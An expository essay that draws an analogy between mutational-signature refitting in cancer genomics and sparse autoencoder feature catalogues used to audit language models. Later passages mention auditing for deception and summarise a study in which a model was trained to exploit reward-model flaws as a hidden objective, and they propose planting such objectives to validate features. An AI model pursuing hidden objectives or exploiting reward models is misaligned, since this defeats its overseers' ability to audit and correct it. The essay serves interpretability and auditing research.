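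Maura and colleagues analysed 30 myelomas by extraction and by refitting. Extraction found five signatures, one of them new, but not SBS3. Refitting with all 30 signatures then in COSMIC found SBS3, along with the tobacco signature and one specific to liver cancer, but missed the new signature, which the catalogue did not contain.

Maura and colleagues then tested whether SBS3 was needed to explain the tumours' mutations. Adding it lowered the reconstruction error by a statistically significant amount, but the fit was about as good without it. When they removed SBS3, most of its mutations went to two other flat signatures, SBS5 and SBS8. Replacing either of those two with SBS3 made the fit clearly worse. A separate test that combines several signs of the repair defect classified none of the 30 tumours as defective when SBS3 was left out of its inputs. They concluded that SBS3 was probably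 a false positive, but said that a larger group of patients could include some real cases.

### Restricting what the program may use

The simplest remedy is to give the program a shorter list of signatures. When Maura and colleagues gave the refitting programs only the signatures that extraction had found in myeloma, the implausible ones disappeared from the results. But someone has to know in advance which processes occur in a tissue, and the program cannot detect any signature missing from the list.

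A short list also doesn't stop over-assignment among the signatures left on it. Rustad, Nadeu and colleagues (2021), in *mmsig*, refitted 82 myeloma samples with only eight signatures, all known to occur in the disease. One of them, SBS-MM1, comes from the chemotherapy drug melphalan, so patients who had never received the drug could not have it. Three programs reconstructed the samples well, with a median cosine similarity of 0.97, but each assigned SBS-MM1 to more than 90% of the samples from untreated patients.

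Many programs try to prevent this by dropping any signature that accounts for less than a fixed share of the mutations, such as 6%. This would fail in the toy example, because F has a 13% share. In the myeloma samples, a 6% threshold removed most of the false SBS-MM1 calls, but it also removed SBS1, a signature of ageing found in all cancers, from many samples that clearly contained it.

Rustad and colleagues instead test each signature in turn and keep it only if removing it lowers the cosine similarity by more than 1%. This eliminated every false SBS-MM1 call and lowered the median similarity by only 0.005. The method worked less well for SBS35, which platinum-based chemotherapy causes. Among 47 leukaemia patients who had never received platinum, their program still found SBS35 in 21%, compared with 70% for deconstructSigs. To rule out these false calls, they also had to check the uncertainty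 of each estimate and whether the mutations favoured one strand of DNA, as real SBS35 mutations do.

### Common signatures first

Another approach treats common and rare signatures differently. *Substitution mutational signatures in whole-genome-sequenced cancers in the UK population*, a 2022 study by Degasperi and colleagues, analysed 12,222 cancers from National Health Service patients and compared them with two other collections, 18,640 cancers in all. According to Technology Networks' *Discovering and categorizing mutational signatures from cancer whole genomes*, samples had a median of five common signatures. Rare signatures appeared in 5% to 15% of samples, usually one per sample.

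The team's refitting program, FitMS, follows this pattern. It first fits the signatures that are common in the tissue, then looks for a rare one that accounts for the remaining mutations. Cancerworld reports that the team's reference set has 82 substitution signatures, so an unrestricted fit would have many chances to go wrong.

The order matters because most detections of a rare signature can be false even when the test is good. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tumours contain a signature, and that a test finds all 100 but also gives a false positive in 5% of the others. Of its 595 positive results, 495 would be false, so a rare entry needs stronger evidence than a common one.

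### Asking how much evidence each signature adds

In MuSiCal, Jin and colleagues measure evidence with the multinomial likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts given a mix of signatures. The program starts from an ordinary fit, then adds or removes signatures one at a time according to how much each changes the likelihood. In the toy example, removing F lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.5, while removing B lowers it by about 4.1 and removing A by far more. Any threshold between 0.5 and 4.1 therefore correctly removes F and keeps A and B.

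Jin and colleagues simulated a tumour containing seven signatures. An ordinary fit to the COSMIC catalogue found all seven and added 18 false ones. No percentage threshold could separate the true signatures from the false ones, because signatures differ in how many mutations are needed to show convincingly that they are present. A signature concentrated in a few channels may need far fewer than a flat one. The likelihood method recovered exactly the seven true signatures over a range of thresholds. A version using cosine similarity did not do so at any threshold.

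The likelihood method's advantage was smaller in a broader benchmark of simulated tumours. Jin and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported signatures that are correct, and recall, the share of true signatures that are reported. They varied the threshold and used the area under the resulting precision-recall curve as a single score. The likelihood method scored 0.872 and the percentage threshold 0.824, so even the better method makes a fair number of mistakes.

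Laboratories can still get different answers from the same tumours. Sliacky and Kovacova (2026) ran five current programs on 427 tumour samples in *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting*. Two programs gave nearly identical results, while a third program's results had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with those of every other program. Some programs used their own built-in signature libraries, which may explain part of the disagreement. The study could not show which program was right.

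### When a general latent goes silent

SAE training guards against over-assignment by penalising or limiting the number of active latents. But the same pressure can make a latent fail to activate in cases it should detect.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this fault feature absorption. It affects hierarchical features, where a specific feature never occurs without a more general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE could represent it with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short". But it can reconstruct the word equally well with one active latent instead of two, by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the general latent inactive on that word.

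Chanin and colleagues first produced the fault with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. But when a specific feature could fire only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The specific feature's latent pointed in a direction that combined both features.

They found the same thing in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 responds to words that start with S, but not to "short", which activates latent 1085 instead. They compared both latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

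Removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect on the model's answer about the first letter than removing any other latent. Removing everything in the latent except its "starts with S" part had no significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that an auditor would have described as the word "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it. They studied first letters because the correct answers are easy to check. They mention that such gaps would matter for detecting deceptive behavior, but did not test this.

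### When a dictionary has too little room

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE without room for two correlated features will mix some of one into the latent for the other.

Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 10%, the frequencies in one of their tests. The features are perpendicular, each has strength 1, and the dictionary has room for one latent. If the latent points along feature 1, it misses feature 2 on 10% of tokens, so the average squared error is 0.10. If it points along 0.96 × feature 1 + 0.29 × feature 2, the error falls to about 0.07. Training therefore pushes the latent toward the mixture, even though the clean latent would be more useful to an auditor. If two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the latent includes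 a negative amount of the feature that lacks its own latent.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represented, they should lose those parts. One new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

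| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Condition | One feature implies the other | The features are correlated |
| Where the second feature is | In its own latent | Missing from the dictionary |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Effect on the latent | Silent in some true cases | Contains part of another feature |

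### When too few latents can fire

A large enough dictionary can still mix features if the SAE allows too few latents to be active at once. The average number of active latents is called L0. Researchers often treat it as a free choice and prefer whichever SAE reconstructs best at a given L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this test can reject a correct dictionary.

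One experiment used artificial data made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. Another SAE, trained with an L0 of 5, had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE had the lower error because, when only five latents can fire, a latent that also contains parts of correlated features reconstructs more of the activation than one that matches a single feature.

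When the SAE's L0 was too low, every latent contained such mixtures, including negative amounts of features that rarely occur with the latent's main feature. The researchers give the example of a French poetry latent containing a negative amount of Harry Potter. An L0 that was too high also caused mixing but left many latents correct. In a smaller test with five features, they started an SAE from the correct dictionary but set its L0 slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that dictionary.

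Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Because mixed latents overlap more, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average began to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also detected labelled concepts best at around that L0. The check is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range.

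Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the shared dictionaries of SharedSAE and *One Adapter Pair per Model* have an L0 below 200. The right L0 depends on the model and layer, so these settings are not necessarily wrong, but a curator should check them before interpreting the entries.

A strong sparsity penalty can also merge a whole family of concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give the example of a fruit direction shared by apple, banana and pear. Each specific concept adds its own part of length α to the shared direction. If k of them are active, separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. A single fruit latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

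λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three active concepts and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375. Zhang and colleagues also call this result absorption, though here the general latent replaces the specific ones. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 of their artificial settings. The evidence from a real model is less direct, because they developed their measure after their preregistered one proved too sensitive to family size.

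### Better reconstruction, worse detection

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared several types of SAE on a larger artificial dataset in *SynthSAEBench*. The dataset has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies and correlations meant to resemble those in a language model. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature, using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

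The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, so an SAE with a high L0 misses fewer of the features that are present but reports more that are absent, an error much like bleeding. Real models may be harder, since all the features in this dataset are simple directions, as SAEs assume.

Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but detected features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, picking whichever best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When the researchers crowded the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed even better and detected features even worse. They appear to exploit accidental overlaps between features, much as the false signature F exploited random surpluses in the mutation counts.

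### Which error costs an auditor more

Rustad and colleagues would rather miss a weak signature than report a false one. This makes sense when a finding could lead directly to treatment, as with SBS3. For an auditor searching a model for hidden behavior, a miss is usually worse. The auditor can spend some time checking a false alarm, by examining the text and strengthening or removing the feature to see what happens, but may never follow up on a feature that was missed.

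Absorption is particularly risky because the affected latent looks reliable. A deception latent could activate on many kinds of lies but not on one kind that has its own latent. Auditors often judge a latent by the examples that activate it most strongly, and these would all look right. The more specific latent would still activate, but the auditor would have to notice it and understand its description. If that latent is rare, it may also be one of the unstable latents that a catalogue leaves out.

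Missing a feature is therefore the worse error during a search, and an auditor should accept some false alarms to avoid it. The number has to stay manageable, since false alarms on 1% of a 32,768-latent dictionary would leave more than 300 features to check. False alarms matter more once the auditor is ready to report a finding, because accusing a developer of training a deceptive model based on one falsely assigned feature would be much like prescribing a drug based on a falsely assigned SBS3 signature.

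### Which remedies carry over

A short candidate list is the remedy least suited to a search. Rustad and colleagues could limit theirs to eight signatures because other researchers had already studied myeloma thoroughly. An auditor who excluded entries that are unusual for a type of model or text could exclude the planted feature they need to find.

Fitting common entries first is more promising, because it keeps rare entries available while requiring more evidence for them. It would also fit general latents to an activation before specific ones, which might counteract absorption. But it cannot repair a dictionary that training has already distorted, so the entries themselves have to be cleaner. If the "short" latent contains the "starts with S" direction, for example, using both latents counts that direction twice.

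Nested dictionaries are meant to achieve this during training. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on a language model that had itself been trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, a latent for female words responded to the name Lily. Lily had its own latent in an SAE with 1,000, and the latent for female words did not respond to the name. A nested dictionary discourages such gaps because its first level has to reconstruct the model's activations without the more specific latents. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption in nested dictionaries, with a small loss in reconstruction.

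The first levels are small dictionaries, so they suffer more from hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss so the two faults partly cancel out. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 for the inner level gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each level at about 0.75 times the next larger one improved several benchmark scores. One of those benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation, has since turned out to be unreliable, as Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that its scores can get worse as an SAE trains for longer. The general idea is sound, but the best weights remain uncertain, and Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight per level cannot always balance both faults for every feature.

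The likelihood method relies on mutation counts varying randomly in a known way, which lets MuSiCal calculate how likely a small surplus is to arise by chance. A catalogue of model features would need a substitute, because a model gives the same activation every time it processes the same text, and nobody has a comparable theory of what an SAE leaves unexplained. A curator could still remove an entry, refit the others and see how much worse the fit becomes, using artificial data to set the threshold. The poor results of Matching Pursuit suggest that this test should not rely on reconstruction alone, so it could also measure how much the model's output changes.

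Bleeding can also be a problem when several models share a dictionary. SharedSAE's training rewards agreement between models, which could lead it to attribute a feature to a model that barely uses it, just as signature extraction can attribute a signature to a tumour that barely carries it. Some crosscoders have the opposite problem and make shared features look specific to one model. Curators could test for bleeding by including a model known to lack a certain feature, much as Rustad and colleagues used patients who had never taken melphalan.

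To find absorption, an auditor can search by direction as well as by description. They could list every latent whose direction is noticeably similar to that of a deception probe, then examine how those latents behave as a group. The "short" latent's similarity of 0.12 is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. The search would also return latents that are merely correlated with deception, so the auditor would have to remove the shared direction from each one and check whether the latent's effect on the model disappears, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short".

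## What counts as evidence that an entry is real

An entry can appear in every extraction run, be clearly distinct from similar entries and still be an error, because sequencing faults can leave patterns as regular as those left by sunlight. COSMIC therefore publishes a table of acceptance criteria for each signature, and much of the evidence in the table comes from outside the extraction.

### COSMIC's evidence table

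The table begins with the study that identified the signature and the COSMIC release that first included it. It then shows whether the sequencing covered the whole genome or only the protein-coding part, the exome.

The next field shows whether the signature appears with different variant callers, the programs that identify which differences between a tumour's DNA and the patient's normal DNA are real mutations. Each caller makes characteristic mistakes, so a pattern that appears with only one is suspect. A similar field records whether the signature appears in data from more than one sequencing centre, which guards against faults in one laboratory's machines or sample preparation.

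Under technical validation, COSMIC records whether an orthogonal technique (one with different sources of error) has confirmed the signature and whether additional studies have replicated it. It also lists any preference for particular bases beyond the mutation's immediate neighbours. Extraction with 96 channels ignores those bases, so a clear preference there is separate evidence that a single process caused the mutations. The last fields give the proposed cause, the support for it, and any experiment that reproduced the signature.

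The entries for three signatures, COSMIC's *SBS88* (2026), COSMIC's *SBS96* (2026) and the SBS40b page described earlier, compare as follows:

| Field | SBS88 | SBS96 | SBS40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Exomes and whole genomes | Whole genomes | Whole genomes |
| Different variant callers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonal technique | Yes | Yes | Yes |
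| Replicated in additional studies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wider sequence preference | A, three and four bases before the mutation | – | – |
| Proposed cause | Colibactin, a bacterial toxin | Unknown | Unknown |
| Support for the cause | Experimental confirmation | Unknown | Unknown |

COSMIC grades this evidence as validated evidence for a real signature, unclear evidence for a real signature, or evidence for an artefact. Neither SBS96 nor SBS40b has a known cause or a supporting experiment, and their tables differ only in replication and in the study that found each signature.

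More is known about the biology of SBS40b, even though its table is weaker. According to COSMIC, its activity is strongly associated with how common clear cell kidney cancer is in a population. For SBS96, COSMIC reports only that it occurs in a small fraction of kidney cancers. Which entry a curator trusted more would depend on whether they preferred a plausible biological explanation (SBS40b) or replication (SBS96).

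A "no" under replication can also mean that nobody has been able to check. Alexandrov and colleagues confirmed every signature in the previous COSMIC version except SBS25, which came from cell lines derived from Hodgkin lymphomas treated with chemotherapy. They had no primary tumours of that kind to examine.

### Keeping the artefacts

Alexandrov and colleagues left 18 signatures out of their main results because they did not think these were likely to be biological, but COSMIC lists the possible artefacts and marks them as such.

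Deleting these entries would be a mistake, because the faults behind them will occur again. Suppose a fault adds 40 false mutations to a tumour's counts. If the catalogue has no entry for that fault, a refitting program has to assign them to real signatures. An entry lets the program assign them to the fault instead, which alerts the laboratory to a problem with its data. Marking the entries as artefacts also lets researchers exclude them all at once.

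### Giving cells a known cause

Studies of tumours can show that a signature is more common in smokers, but patients' exposures are uncontrolled and their genomes differ. Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, avoided both problems by treating a single line of human stem cells with 79 agents, most of them known or suspected carcinogens. The agents included simulated sunlight and benzo[a]pyrene, which is found in tobacco smoke.

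For each agent, Kucab and colleagues used a dose that was toxic to about half of the cells. They then isolated single cells and grew each into a colony. Cells in a treated dish all have different mutations, so each mutation would be too diluted to detect if the whole dish were sequenced, but a colony grown from one cell carries that cell's mutations throughout. The team sequenced 324 colonies and subtracted the mutations that the parent cells already had.

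Control cells, which received only a solvent or culture medium, still gained about 245 substitutions per genome, with a characteristic profile. An agent's colonies therefore had to have significantly more mutations than the controls and a clearly different profile. The researchers also graded each signature by how consistent it was between colonies. They then subtracted the background mutations seen in the controls, so if a colony had 980 substitutions, they would attribute about 735 to the agent.

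Forty-one of the 79 agents produced substitution signatures. The signature from simulated sunlight had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to that of ultraviolet-associated cancers. The signature from aristolochic acid, a plant toxin linked to cancers of the urinary tract, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the one found in those cancers.

However, a match doesn't always identify the cause. The pollutant dibenzo[a,l]pyrene left a signature similar to that of aristolochic acid, an unrelated chemical, because both damage the base adenine. Negative results are also hard to interpret. Three agents produced a signature only when the researchers added liver enzymes, and three others only without them. Acetaldehyde produced no signature at either dose tested, although Alexandrov and colleagues cite other experiments in which it produced one.

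Zou, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures caused by replication errors and endogenous DNA*, investigated causes inside the cell. They disabled 42 genes involved in copying or repairing DNA, one at a time, and an unrelated gene as a control, then grew the cells for 15 days without adding any source of damage. If cells missing a gene developed a signature, that gene must normally prevent those mutations.

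Some colonies had few mutations, and a small sample can look unusual by chance. To allow for this, the researchers drew random samples of 50 to 10,000 mutations from the control profile and measured how similar samples of each size were to the full profile. They counted a disabled gene as having a signature only if its colonies were less similar to the control than chance would explain for that number of mutations. Nine genes passed, all among the 42. The method was deliberately strict and probably missed weaker signatures.

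One of the nine is OGG1, which removes a form of oxidised guanine from DNA. Disabling OGG1 produced a pattern much like SBS18, which supports the view that oxidation causes SBS18. Disabling another gene, UNG, produced a profile with 0.88 similarity to signature 30. But earlier work had linked signature 30 to a different gene, NTHL1, so Zou and colleagues concluded that UNG was probably not its source.

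### Bacteria in a miniature gut

The experiment behind SBS88 is perhaps the best model for validating a catalogue entry. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* carry a group of genes called pks, which lets them make colibactin, a toxin that damages DNA. In *Mutational signature in colorectal cancer caused by genotoxic pks+ E. coli*, Pleguezuelos-Manzano, Puschhof and colleagues repeatedly injected such a strain into human intestinal organoids, which are small pieces of gut tissue grown from stem cells, over five months so that enough mutations would build up.

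Other organoids received the same strain without clbQ, a gene it needs to make active colibactin. The two strains grew equally well, so any difference between the organoids should come from the toxin. A distinctive substitution signature appeared only in the organoids exposed to colibactin. When the researchers restored the gene, the signature returned, with a similarity of 0.95 to the original. It also appeared in organoids from a second cell line, with a weaker match of 0.77.

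The researchers then looked for the signature in patients by running NMF on 496 colorectal metastases, without using the organoid data. One of the extracted signatures matched theirs at 0.95. While their paper was in revision, another group reported nearly the same pattern in healthy colon tissue. That group did not know the cause but had found that it was active only in early childhood.

COSMIC (2020) added the signature in its July release. Estimates of how common it is have since changed. Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues found it at high levels in 7.5% of the colorectal metastases and 5.0% of the tumours in a second collection. Rosendahl Huber, Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *Improved detection of colibactin-induced mutations by genotoxic E. coli in organoids*, used a dedicated classifier and estimated that 12% of colorectal cancers have colibactin mutations. So even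 when there is good evidence that an entry is real, a program may still miss some of the places where it occurs.

### A signature accepted without a cause

Curators cannot wait for an experiment in every case. SBS_D, the colorectal signature that disappears when tumours with faulty repair are included, received the provisional COSMIC name SBS111 in 2026. Its cause was listed as unknown. The researchers had extracted the signature in an earlier study but had not reported it as new.

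By convention, a signature counts as new if no mixture of known signatures can rebuild it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. SBS_D scored exactly 0.90 with a mixture of SBS1, SBS5, SBS18 and SBS34, so it was treated as that mixture. But another signature from the same tumours was already a near-perfect match for SBS18. *Identification and Validation of a Previously Missed Mutational Signature in Colorectal Cancer* tested whether SBS_D and SBS18 behave differently in ways their profiles do not show.

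One test used the timing of mutations. Tumours often duplicate parts of their chromosomes. A mutation on both copies of a duplicated region happened before the duplication, and one on only a single copy probably happened afterwards. SBS_D was mostly active late, while SBS18 was active early or throughout.

The researchers also compared where the mutations lie relative to nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around. SBS18 mutations were more common near nucleosomes and SBS_D mutations less common. Both tests require assigning mutations to signatures by profile first, so they are not fully independent of the extraction. But mistakes in the assignment would tend to make the two signatures look more alike, so they probably don't explain the differences.

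Finally, the researchers found SBS_D in three other collections, one of 390 tumours mostly from the United States, one of 694 from Sweden and one of 1,532 from the United Kingdom. Two other extraction programs also found it in the original tumours.

SBS_D still faces a serious objection, because by the usual threshold it is not new. When the researchers allowed every COSMIC signature into the mixture, they could rebuild SBS_D with a similarity of 0.98. The largest part of that mixture was SBS10c, which comes from tumours with mutations in POLD1, an enzyme that copies DNA. The researchers rejected SBS10c as the explanation because their tumours had no POLD1 mutations, and because tumours that do have them carry 10 to 100 times as many mutations.

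They suspect instead that the same copying and repair systems become slightly less accurate late in a tumour's growth. If so, SBS111 is arguably a mild form of a known process. They acknowledge that larger collections may split or change it, and that only experiments can establish the cause. Their case that SBS_D is distinct from SBS18 is much stronger than their case for where it comes from.

### Equivalent tests for features

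A feature catalogue could ask for similar kinds of evidence:

| Evidence for a signature | Counterpart for a feature | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Different variant callers | Different types of SAE | A pattern that one training method creates |
| Orthogonal technique | A linear probe trained on labelled text | A latent that helps reconstruction but matches no concept |
| Additional studies | New seeds and new collections of text | An accident of one run or one collection |
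| Untreated control cells | A model with random weights | A pattern that exists in the text alone |
| Exposure or knockout experiment | Changing the latent, or training with a known objective | A correlation mistaken for a function |

A feature's description needs a separate test. In the usual procedure, a language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. One common score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the second model's accuracy on passages that activate the latent and its accuracy on passages that don't, so guessing scores 0.5.

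The choice of inactive passages can make a poor description look good. Suppose a latent responds only to abbreviated country names in court citations, but is described only as "legal text". In a test with 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, the second model might label all of the active passages and 49 of the inactive ones correctly, for a score of 0.99. Now suppose 10,000 passages in a million are legal text, and the latent is active on 200 of those 10,000. An auditor who relied on the description to predict when the latent is active would be wrong about 98% of the legal passages. Testing on inactive passages that resemble the active ones would reveal the problem.

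A low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless, even on a good test. Some of the many latents without a clear label in the SharedSAE study may be like SBS96, which is reproducible but unexplained.

### Controls with random weights

The most damaging criticism of description scores is that they can be similar for trained and untrained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights and comparing the latents' automated interpretability scores with those of latents from trained models.

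A network with random weights still transforms each word in a consistent way, so its activations contain information about the text. A latent that responds to the word "bridge" can have an accurate description even though the model has learned nothing about bridges. A high score for the description shows that the latent follows a pattern in the text, but an auditor could easily mistake the score for evidence of what the model has learned.

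*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines in which the latents' directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behavior, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72. In artificial data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

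The best available reply is that other tests do separate learned features from these controls. One test is whether features recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurrence was much rarer in a GPT-2 with random weights. The test should also identify dictionaries with random directions, because two such dictionaries would share almost no directions. This supports using SAEs as a source of catalogue entries, but a description score alone is still not good evidence that an entry is real.

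Curators could use the random model to measure the background, as Kucab and colleagues used untreated cells. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of latents from a trained model and 40% from a random one pass the description test. If latents that reflect only the text pass at the same rate in both models, they could make up as much as two thirds (40/60) of the trained model's passing entries. If adding a recurrence test lowered the pass rates to 45% and 5%, that maximum would fall to one ninth (5/45).

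The comparison should account for how often a latent is active, since a rare latent provides few examples and can score well or badly by chance. Zou and colleagues drew random samples from their control profile, and a curator could adapt this method by grouping the random model's latents by frequency. Each new entry would then have to outscore the random latents in its frequency group.

Latents that fail this comparison, or that respond to padding or to a position in the text, should stay in the catalogue but be flagged, as artefacts are in COSMIC. An auditor who finds one in a new model will then know not to read much into it.

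### Replication and intervention

Recurrence across seeds is weaker replication than COSMIC's standard, which calls for additional studies. Changing the seed is like running NMF again on the same tumours. Training SAEs on different text comes closer to COSMIC's standard. Peng and colleagues did this with embedding models and found only partial overlap. A feature about court citations is unlikely to recur in text that contains none, so a curator should record whether the new text had enough relevant material for the feature to appear. SBS25 is an example of why this matters.

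Linear probes are a useful orthogonal technique because they learn from labelled examples instead of by reconstructing activations. But somebody has to name the concept and label the text first, so probes cannot check a latent that has no description. Similarly, nobody can design an exposure experiment for SBS96 without a suspected cause.

Experiments on the running model can test what a latent does. Steering strengthens latent i by adding its direction, and ablation removes its contribution:

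steering: x → x + αdᵢ

ablation: x → x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

The number α sets the strength. Any large enough change to the activations will disturb the model's output, so the experiment needs a control with a random direction of the same length. The editing results of Korznikov and colleagues show that a success can mean little without a comparison.

A more precise control separates the part of the latent that is supposed to matter from the rest, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" latent. Deleting clbQ was a similar control, since it removed the toxin and left the rest of the bacterium intact.

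A latent that fails a steering test may still be real. The month-name detectors that Ognev and colleagues strengthened without effect may provide information that the model uses only in certain contexts, or that later layers ignore. An entry should therefore list evidence about what activates a latent separately from evidence about its effects. It should also give the steering strengths and contexts tested, since Kucab and colleagues found that an agent's effect can depend on the conditions.

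### Planting a known cause

Steering shows what a latent does, but not where it came from. Exposure experiments show the origin of a mutational signature, and the nearest equivalent for features is to train a model with a known objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs. Wu and Che also planted objectives to test their atlases.

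Such experiments provide a correct answer about the model's behavior, but they do not show which latent, if any, represents the objective. The training might create a new feature, spread the objective over several, or strengthen one that the model already had. Ultraviolet light causes four signatures in COSMIC, so a single cause need not produce a single entry. Artificial data such as SynthSAEBench do provide the correct answer for every feature, but these features are simpler than those in a real model.

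A stricter experiment could follow the design behind SBS88. Researchers would train two copies of one model on nearly identical text, with the objective planted in only one copy. A candidate latent should become active only in that copy. They would repeat the training from a different base model, much as Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues used a second organoid line. Then they would look for the same latent in unmodified models, using dictionaries trained without any information from the experiment.

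That last step matters most for a shared catalogue. An objective planted through brief extra training may leave a stronger or simpler trace than one that develops over a full training run. If the latent never appears outside the modified models, the entry describes the experiment and should be labelled that way.

To find out where an ordinary feature comes from, researchers would need something closer to a gene knockout. They could train small models from scratch on text with one subject removed, and check which latents fail to form. This would take a lot of compute even for a few dozen subjects, because each would need training runs with several seeds and a matched control. It also wouldn't work well for a tendency such as deception, which appears in so many kinds of text that nobody could remove it cleanly. The cause of most entries in a feature catalogue would probably have to be listed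 as unknown for a long time, as it still is for SBS96.

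## Reading a new model against the catalogue

Refitting a tumour means solving X ≈ W H for the exposures, H, with the signatures, W, already known. The Reference Feature Atlas, Wu and Che's method for language models, instead starts with a known H and solves for W. H is the strength of every latent on every token, taken from models they have already studied, and W holds the new model's own direction for each latent. The new model's coordinates therefore don't have to match any other model's.

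### Panel, attachment and residual

The atlas starts as an ordinary crosscoder over a reference panel of k models, with one encoder E, one code z, and a decoder Dᵢ for each model's activations xᵢ. Training minimises

Σᵢ FVU(xᵢ, Dᵢ z), with z = TopK(E(x₁, …, xₖ))

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the model's mean activation. The selection rule is BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. Wu and Che then describe the latents and freeze the dictionary.

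When a new model arrives, the auditor runs it and the panel on the same neutral text. The panel supplies z, the new model supplies its activations y, and the auditor fits one matrix T by minimising

FVU(y, T z)

Column j of T is the new model's direction for latent j, and its length gives the support score in each record. The descriptions do not change.

The last step is to subtract what the atlas can reconstruct and train a second, smaller SAE on the remainder:

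r = y − T z, minimising FVU(r, R c), with c = TopK(F(r))

F and R are the encoder and decoder of this second SAE. Its latents are new, so they need their own descriptions and tests. Wu and Che treat a strong latent in this SAE, together with weak support in the atlas, as the typical sign of a mechanism missing from the panel.

### What a support score can miss

The code z comes entirely from the panel, so on a given text it is the same for every new model. If the phishing latent fires on a request, that is evidence about the request and the panel, but not yet about the new model. Wu and Che count it as evidence about the new model only if the model also has a long direction for the latent, the latent tracks the behavior under audit, or changing the latent changes the output.

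They did find that atlas entries can be used to control a model outside the panel. They strengthened up to ten of the latents most associated with refusing harmful requests, using the directions in T. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

Support scores for rare latents are less trustworthy. In one set of tests, Wu and Che fitted T for Mistral on 300 documents, which gave 52,622 aligned token positions for 65,536 latents. With more unknowns than equations, they used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so picks out one solution. Under that penalty, a latent that never fires in the 300 documents gets a direction of length zero, whether or not the new model represents the concept. An auditor could easily mistake that zero for a missing safety mechanism.

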